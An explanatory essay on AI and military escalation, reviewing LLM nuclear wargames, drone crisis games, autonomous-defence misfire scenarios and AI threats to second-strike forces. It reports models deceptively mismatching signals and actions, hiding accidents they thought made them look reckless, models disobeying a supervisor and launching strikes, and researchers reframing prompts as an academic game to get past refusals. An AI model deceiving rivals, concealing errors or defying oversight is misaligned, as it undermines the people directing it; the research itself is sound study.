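The two imaginary states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons and a cautious leader. Beta has a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing describes as unpredictable. The cause of the dispute varies across seven scenarios, which include a race for rare minerals and a report that the enemy is about to strike.

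Each turn has three phases, and the text from each one feeds into the next:

1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, the rival's credibility and its own skill at judging both.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next move and states how confident it is.
3. **Decision.** It issues a public signal of what it intends and then chooses an action, which need not match.

Both sides move at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over. A threat therefore can't influence the rival's move until the next turn. Each player also sees a record of how well its rival's recent actions matched the rival's signals, and large deceptions stay on the record longer.

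The models choose their actions from an escalation ladder, a list of moves in order of severity. The strategist Herman Kahn described one with 44 rungs in 1965, and Payne's has 30. The models receive a description of each option but not its numerical value.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
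| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Nuclear attack on a homeland base; multiple tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities; a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

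The side that makes the higher move gains territory in proportion to the gap. A side wins at once if it leads by five points. Otherwise, the side ahead when time runs out wins. Threats at 850 and 950 count for no more than a threat at 350 until one side has taken an action at 450 or above.

Payne also added accidents. Any action at 125 or above has a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the player chose. Only that player knows it was an accident.

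### Claude against Claude

The shortest of the three games in which a model played against itself lasted seven turns. Claude Sonnet 4 led both Alpha, a rising power, and Beta, the established one. Payne does not always identify which side wrote a passage, but the arguments usually fit only one role.

On the first turn, Alpha called this its decisive moment, despite having a smaller army. Beta called its own opening move "moderate" and expected its reputation for unpredictability to provoke an overreaction. On turn 2, Alpha wrote about keeping its early momentum while managing the escalation ladder. By turn 4, the game had reached the ladder's nuclear rungs.

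By turn 5 Alpha was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It reasoned that it could not win by conventional means alone and turned to nuclear signalling. Beta wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It then ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, because backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. On turn 6 Alpha wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but it still threatened Beta's cities.

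Alpha repeated that threat on turn 7, at 850, while Beta threatened only Alpha's forces, at 350. The gap of 500 gave Alpha enough territory to win, a swing of nearly nine points in two turns.

Alpha had written that its threat would create "maximum pressure for their withdrawal", but Beta never withdrew. Alpha gained the territory because the rules awarded it to the player with the higher move, and its threat counted in full only because a player had already used nuclear weapons. The threat therefore did not succeed in Schelling's sense, which requires the target to decide to give in.

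### What the nuclear threats achieved

At least one side made a nuclear signal in every game, and both did so in 95% of games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Press coverage mixed the two findings. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported threats of nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of them.

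Each figure means 20 games out of 21. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went above 125. Payne's count of tactical use is slightly loose because it includes every action from 450 upwards, and the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. Such actions were also a small share of all moves. Excluding the last turn of each game, the models took 28 of them in a tournament of about 650 moves.

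Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in the main text, but the appendix lists 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") had about the same success as nuclear-level actions overall, and opponents de-escalated after 27% of the 285 threats.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The figures show that the models seldom retreated under nuclear pressure, which is evidence more about compellence than deterrence. Only a step down counts as success, so a player that had planned to advance but stayed where it was because of a threat counts as a failure. Payne also gives no rate of de-escalation after ordinary moves to compare with the 25% after nuclear threats.

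No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of moves. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules may be a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. Payne's players could not end a crisis with a trade, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba, because they had nothing to trade. A concession could only lose them ground in a contest that Payne describes as zero-sum. The briefings also warned against weakness, and in one scenario the leader read that backing down would set off "a cascade of defections" among allies. The scoring leaves out the interests that enemies share, which were Schelling's starting point. People might also have refused to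 concede under these rules, but Payne did not run the game with human players.

The simulation also largely lacks a shared disaster. The rules record mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. A side that chooses it alone loses some of its forces but gains territory for making the higher move, and can win. Under the critical risk formula, almost any risk is worth taking when disaster would bring only a small loss.

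The results on reputation are more informative. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and acted accordingly. It made 241 of the 285 conditional threats but seldom carried them out. Its rivals treated its assurances as more credible than its threats and kept advancing. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them in 70% of its moves in the middle of the escalation ladder. Its opponents had this pattern in their records but did not adjust to it.

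Payne also argues that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible, but the evidence for this is thin. In games against copies of themselves, Claude and GPT-5.2 both rated their opponents as highly credible, yet one game ended in seven turns and the other ran for the full forty.

Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Players were prompted to consider telling the other side about the accident, but no model did. Some wrote privately that the mistake might help by making them look reckless. Their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate and drew conclusions about the other leader's character.

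### Deadlines and all-out war

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of forty turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the players knew about, although half of these games ended in a knockout well before the deadline. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the records were:

| | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
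| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of its games with one. It reached 450 in one of the six games without a deadline (its game against itself counts twice, once for each side) and in every game with one. On the last turn of the mineral race, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike and won. Critical risk predicts more escalation under a deadline, because conceding is worse when no turns are left to recover.

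The models reached all-out nuclear war (1000) three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a scenario in which both players were told that the side striking first would probably survive. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) and multiple tactical strikes (725), and the simulation's accident rule raised each to 1000. GPT-5.2 had described the tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", while Gemini had predicted that it was bluffing.

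*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects that the accidents could only escalate the conflict. It also points out that in one passage Payne treats GPT-5.2 as willing to reach all-out war, although the model never chose it.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's reversal. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. But the scenarios also differed. In the deadline games, leaders were told that they faced a nuclear attack, the overthrow of their government or the loss of every mineral deposit, while the other games were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

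Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did separate them, in a much simpler game. Two players choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and an attack by either ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack a passive rival. Peace ranks second, mutual attack third, and being attacked while passive last. Four models played 80 games in each version. When the players did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew it would end after ten periods, every game did.

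The standard argument for attacking is backward induction. A player should attack in the last period because it has no future cooperation to protect. Its rival can anticipate this and should attack one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Knowing when the game ends can therefore be enough to make models more aggressive, at least when the payoffs favor attacking. Chupilkin also found that letting players send each other public messages cut the share of games ending in an attack to 42.5%.

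### Later tests with different rules

The closest study to a replication is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list.

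In the first version, the players avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the objective matters more than the model, but each version had only a few runs. Both the goals and the available moves differed from Payne's, and League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

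*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar result. In its game about sovereignty over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario presented the dispute as an opportunity for coercion.

A much larger test came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country, and put every question to each model five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

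At the other extreme, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and Touchent told the models their leadership expected to win. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the choice as an academic game.

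GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
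| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless enemy | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, since a forty-turn game offers many more chances to fire than a single question. Even so, no single number here measures GPT-5.2's general readiness to use nuclear weapons. The lowest figure comes from a test with no score to win. The two highest come from games that GPT-5.2 could win by escalating, and in Touchent's it could do so without penalty. That fits League and Dawson's suspicion about objectives.

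Even a change of language could affect how often a model launched. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. In a further experiment, with the prompt kept in English, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in every language.

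### Do the models reason about coercion?

Payne's models wrote fluently about credibility, resolve and windows of opportunity. The simplest explanation is that their training data included the work of nuclear strategists. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the available writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and commitment much more than how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the exaggeration and miss most of the doubts.

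Some of the models' language came straight from the prompts. Gemini wrote about its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase from Beta's briefing. Claude justified its final threat against a copy of itself by quoting the scenario's line that the opportunity might not come again. The prompts also mentioned rungs and escalation control, so the models' talk of a ladder is unsurprising. When Gemini called unpredictability a strategic asset, it was partly playing a leader whom Payne had made unpredictable.

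Language models can also recite what they have learned instead of responding to the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier.

But copying cannot explain everything in Payne's results. The three models read the same briefings and behaved very differently. Claude reached exactly 850 in ten of its fourteen games and never went higher. Its stated reason was that a threat against cities showed resolve without using strategic weapons. The models also forecast their rivals' moves fairly well, at least until a deadline changed how those rivals played. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move about two-thirds of the time. Forecasts this accurate must draw on the history of the particular game.

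It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning causes the choice. Payne had the models write their reflections first, but a model can still write one thing and do another, as Claude did when it noted that it might be underrating the risk and then threatened cities. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, found a similar mismatch when they gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of students. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, but they chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as did the students. The closest model matched the students' choices 54% of the time in the first round, and no model matched them more than a third of the time in the second.

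### Advice in a crisis

A government that consulted one of these models would first have to deal with its inconsistent answers. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the opposite answer next time. Asking many times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

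The advice also depends on details that an official might not see as part of the question. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But an official who adds a deadline to the prompt, or asks how to settle a dispute on favourable terms, may unintentionally push the model towards force.

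Payne's accident results point to another danger. An adviser that treats every unexpected move as deliberate would have misjudged the unintended U-2 incidents of the Cuban crisis. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, worries that AI advice could also make leaders overconfident, for instance by persuading them that a first strike would destroy more of an enemy's forces than it would. This concern is about future systems, and none of these experiments tested it.

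An AI adviser could also change the bargaining itself. Brinkmanship depends on neither side knowing how much risk the other will accept. League and Dawson suggest that a state could better predict its rival's decisions if it knew which model the rival consulted. The state could run the same model thousands of times and look for the point at which the model advised backing down. The rival could defend itself by keeping its prompts secret or ignoring the model's advice.

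The experiments are much weaker evidence about launch decisions. They did not measure what officials do with a model's recommendation, and a model's move in a game that rewards escalation does not show what would happen in a real crisis. The models named in the 2026 studies date from 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones that may behave differently. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will stay in control. Their count, which includes Russia, is broader than the set of pledges described earlier.

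Such statements assume that a model used in military operations would follow its instructions. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models in simulations and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

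## Drones and autonomous forces in wargames of conventional crises

Armed forces are much more willing to let a machine fly a reconnaissance mission or run a ship's air defences than launch a nuclear weapon. About 100 countries have access to military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Most have a human pilot on the ground, but the United States and China are also investing in autonomous systems, which choose some of their own actions. If two forces using such systems met in a crisis, the first shots might destroy only machines.

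Scholars disagree about whether sending drones instead of crewed forces would make a crisis safer. A government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge, so it may let the loss pass. But its rival can work this out and may shoot down more drones. The rival may also doubt that a government sending only machines cares enough about the dispute to risk lives.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

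In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same crisis with crewed aircraft and with drones. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre.

In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 aeroplane whose crew of four had all died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

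All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. The crewed-aircraft teams chose to hit Katunian military sites or any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies, and two sent troops into Katunia to carry out the recovery. The sample is very small, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because if three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever scenario they read, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times.

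The players' conversations help explain the gap. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". An army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said that "the gloves are off". But every team talked mostly about preventing the next attack, and even the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked a single missile site and another picked hangars, to keep casualties down.

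The wargame could not separate the effect of the crew's deaths from the effect of having people on board, because the entire crew died. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers and varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they responded more harshly to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

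Katunia could not reply in these games, so they measured only the first response to a single loss. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting drones down, especially in a state with few drones. The drones also had human pilots on the ground, and a government might respond differently to losing an autonomous aircraft whose software had set its route into danger.

### Drone incidents outside the games

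In real incidents too, states have often responded less forcefully when the aircraft shot down had no crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Donald Trump remarked that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. These cases differ in other ways too, so they can't show by themselves that the absence of a crew explains the milder responses.

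In 2025 Russia repeatedly flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. MIT News presents the contrast as part of a wider pattern in which drone incidents rarely lead to major military responses. But the governments were more willing to fire on drones than on the jets. The absence of a crew seems to make it easier to fire first and to make retaliation less likely.

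In a wargame run by Lin-Greenberg, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones add rungs to the escalation ladder, giving states more ways to act without starting a war. But he also warns of moral hazard, because leaders who see drones as low-risk may use force more often. Suppose an incident with a crewed aircraft has a 1% chance of leading to war and a drone incident has a 0.2% chance. If a state would risk one crewed flight but ten drone flights, and every flight led to an incident, using drones would roughly double the total risk of war, to about 2%.

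Restraint after losing a drone also has little bearing on how a state responds to a drone attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries it had smuggled deep into Russia and hit long-range bombers, some of them nuclear-capable, at several air bases. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, but it bombarded Ukrainian cities heavily in the days that followed. Ukraine had risked no pilots, but Russia had lost bombers, so the reason for restraint in the Predator game did not apply to Russia.

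In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought a four-day conflict in which both used AI-augmented weapons. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, says it was probably the first such conflict between nuclear-armed rivals. False reports, some generated by AI, filled social media in both countries and pushed the two sides towards more aggressive positions. It is hard to say whether uncrewed weapons helped to contain the fighting or made it easier to begin.

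### Uncrewed forces as signals of resolve

A line of drones does not commit a government to fight the way American trip-wire troops did in Cold War Europe. If a government would not go to war over the loss of a Predator drone, placing one in an enemy's path is a weak commitment to fight.

RAND researchers used a wargame to explore whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game. It is set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems.

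The researchers concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both can be true if observers judge a commitment partly by what the forces can do. For example, an ally might feel well protected by a hundred armed drones, while an enemy still wonders how the United States would respond to losing them.

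The players also showed resolve by changing how much their systems could do without people. Giving a machine more freedom is a mild form of tying hands, but a rival cannot check a drone's software setting, just as it cannot check whether an automated nuclear launcher has an override.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the researchers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another while nobody cared, but the fighting spread until people died, and "it was a different game after that". Wong said the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage.

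This was a single exploratory game with no matching version in which people controlled everything, so it can't show how much of the escalation was due to speed or whether other players would have avoided it. The machines were also imaginary, and their behaviour depended on people's assumptions about them. The game supports the claim that such a sequence is plausible more strongly than the claim that it is likely.

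### An AI defence system that fires by mistake

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run a crisis game about AI many times. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) lists sessions from August 2023 to November 2024 with people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 214 experts in 48 teams. The human games are informative by themselves, although the paper is best known for comparing them with language models.

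Teams of players advise the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group, and the group's crews cannot keep up. A new AI system can link all the ships' defences, tell friend from foe and choose targets. It can wait for a person to approve each shot or fire by itself, which makes the ships 25% to 30% more effective in combat. The teams recommend rules for using the system.

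In the second half, the president has switched the system on, whatever the teams advised. A destroyer that is part of the system fires on the militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. The teams must then decide how to respond to China.

The researchers randomly varied three details of the scenario. Teams read that the AI assessed threats correctly either 70% to 85% or 95% to 99% of the time. Their crews either were well trained or had only basic training. After the accident, China either moved to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan or protested and called for calm. China's response affected the teams' choices, but neither the AI's accuracy nor the crews' training had a detectable effect.

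The lack of an effect for accuracy is surprising, because the two versions of the system differ so much. The scenario mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. If the system had to judge 200 of them, the better version would make 2 to 10 mistakes and the worse version 30 to 60. Perhaps players thought any error rate was too high, or gave little weight to a percentage in a long briefing. With only 48 teams, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

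Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, played on the Chinese side in a later version of the wargame in autumn 2025. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group kept a person in charge of firing, even as the crisis grew worse. In Keating's group, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, because this was written into the script.

The groups' caution is encouraging, but none of them faced a real missile or the loss of a real ship. Because the misfire happens whatever the players decide, these games can't show whether keeping a person in charge would prevent one. The players are also on the side whose machine killed people. The government whose people died may face the harder decision, since it has to judge whether blaming the computer is just an excuse.

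### Escalation at machine speed

Escalation caused by a malfunction of this kind is accidental. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, distinguishes it from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without realizing that the other will see the act as an escalation. Fast machines could cause inadvertent escalation even if nothing malfunctions.

Suppose a patrol drone turns towards a rival's ship to get a clearer picture. The ship's defences classify the turn as an attack and shoot the drone down. The software coordinating the drone's fleet detects the missile launch and fires at the ship. Both programs have followed their rules, and both governments hear about the exchange only after sailors have died. A human officer might have considered that the drone was only gathering information. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding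 signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, fears a "flash war" that starts the way the flash crash of 2010 did. In that crash, trading programs reacted to one another's sales and drove share prices down too quickly for people to intervene trade by trade.

The comparison with automated trading helps show how programs that are harmless on their own can be dangerous when they interact, but it is a less reliable guide to how a war would unfold. A war at sea should develop more slowly than a market crash, because ships and aircraft take time to move and eventually run out of missiles, whereas trading programs all respond to the same prices and can act in thousandths of a second. But a market has an operator who can stop it. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in a key futures market helped halt the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most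 extreme trades. Two hostile navies have no such operator to pause the fighting or reverse their losses.

Armed forces also have more reason than traders to keep control. In a 2019 paper, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, imagined the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous weapons. President Kennedy could have programmed his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the quarantine line. This might have convinced Moscow that he would enforce the line, but Kennedy would have had to trust the system not to make a mistake. Horowitz noted that militaries in a crisis value few things more than "informational awareness and control over decisions". In the actual quarantine, American commanders could hold their fire if a Soviet ship had not received its orders to turn back.

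Speed can cause trouble even if people approve every shot. Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, gave Keating the example of a conventional long-range missile that is aimed at a target in China but fails to launch. An AI system managing the battle might recommend firing from a submarine just off the Chinese coast instead. That would make military sense, but China would have seconds rather than minutes to decide whether the attack was nuclear.

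The expectation of speed can also be dangerous. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, told Keating that a rapid American victory in a war over Taiwan could put pressure on China to use nuclear weapons right away. This is a crisis stability problem in which the fear of sudden conventional defeat replaces the fear of a nuclear first strike. Because that fear depends on what leaders believe about the other side's AI, exaggerated claims about a new system could do as much harm as the system itself.

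Horowitz thinks the danger is smaller for countries that are confident their nuclear forces would survive. Such a country could lose a battle quickly and still have time to decide what to do next. He also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The new agreement would give governments a regular way to share information about the systems they deploy.

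China might refuse to sign such an agreement or might ignore it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution on safety rules for uncrewed craft near Chinese forces. According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China did not. An American drone that keeps its distance is less likely to cause a collision, whatever rules the Chinese drone follows.

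## AI that could find or disable an opponent's nuclear forces

For decades, nuclear-armed states have been confident that their forces would survive an attack because submarines are hard to hear, missile launchers on lorries are hard to find, and nobody can shoot down hundreds of warheads at once. Overcoming each of these obstacles depends partly on picking out faint patterns in a mass of data, which AI does well.

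Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and later explained their argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They describe three ways an attacker could remove a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy every weapon in one blow, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", cut the links through which leaders order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back. They think AI is unlikely to make any of these methods reliable enough for a government to risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

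Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a country with a large lead in AI could make one affordable by the mid-2030s.

### How complete a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has the same chance, *q*, of destroying each one before it can be launched. On average, 200 × (1 − *q*) warheads survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *q*²⁰⁰.

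| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

To be 99% sure of facing no retaliation, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995% per warhead, or one miss in 20,000 attempts. It could not measure that rate beforehand, because it could not rehearse the attack on the real submarines and launchers.

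Strategists disagree about how much a partial success would matter. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the damage would be so terrible that stopping the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The critical risk formula gives this view some support, since a state that expects to lose less in a war will accept a higher risk of war. AI could therefore give a government more bargaining power even if it didn't enable that government to disarm its rival, provided that its leaders would see losing a few cities as a smaller disaster than losing many.

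### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large lorries. Crews hide these launchers in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud cover. American satellites and listening posts probably collect more data about them than analysts can review. Winter-Levy suggests a state could train software on pictures of the launchers, many taken at public parades, and use it to narrow the search.

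In the unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a mobile launcher might be, so a larger area requires more warheads. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 55 square kilometres. Faster analysis can therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs. The defender can increase that number by using faster launchers, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area.

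Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough to destroy it. The attacker has to pass the position to a weapon, and the launcher can move while the weapon is on its way. The attack has to work against every launcher in a large country at about the same time. The defender can respond with nets over roads, dummy lorries and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites. AI could also help the defender deceive the attacker. Lonergan cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may be a "fog of war machine" that improves decoys and false signals more than it improves the search for real weapons.

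Pimpale would use a large constellation of radar satellites, which can image the ground at night and through cloud. This would leave fewer gaps in coverage for a launcher to move in, though a good dummy may look much like a real launcher on radar.

For months during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find and destroy them, according to AI Frontiers. Destroying launchers one at a time is useful in a conventional war, but an attacker targeting nuclear forces would have to destroy them all within minutes or hours, probably over a country with much stronger air defences than Iran's, and would not get a second attempt.

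Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is more impressed by tracking. Bracken compares it to the phone apps that American car insurers use to follow their customers. These apps build up a pattern of behaviour detailed enough to show whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison illustrates how AI can combine small, mundane pieces of data into a reliable identification. It is limited, though, because customers agree to install the app in return for a discount, while a missile crew can avoid this kind of tracking by leaving its phones at the base.

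### Submarines

Missile submarines are even harder to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but the sea distorts it and other noise, much of it from shipping, drowns it out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

AI could help find submarines by combining many weak clues. These include faint sounds, the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, and the wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface, which radar satellites can sometimes detect. Sensors could monitor narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and underwater drones could try to follow any submarine that came through.

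Horowitz doubts that these drones could find and track submarines. They would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, yet they are small, have limited power and cannot easily communicate under water. Covering even the known passages would take so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics matter as much as better AI. Pimpale thinks satellites could do more of the searching, and that their lasers could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres. But lasers need clear weather, radar shows wakes only in certain conditions, and Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could track a submarine continuously.

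Submarines can also resist detection with jamming and with decoys that play recorded submarine noise. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, where their own forces can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least another 20 years.

The Cold War record is a reason for some caution about that forecast. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realized, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Still, the Americans never came close to being able to sink the whole fleet at once. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could mean missing the equivalent of the entire arsenal in the example above.

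### Command systems

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Pimpale still expects attackers to confuse or delay a rival's warning system rather than take it over.

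Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten a second strike, and the hardest for outsiders to judge. Even a short delay might help the attacker by giving it more time to hunt for launchers and submarines.

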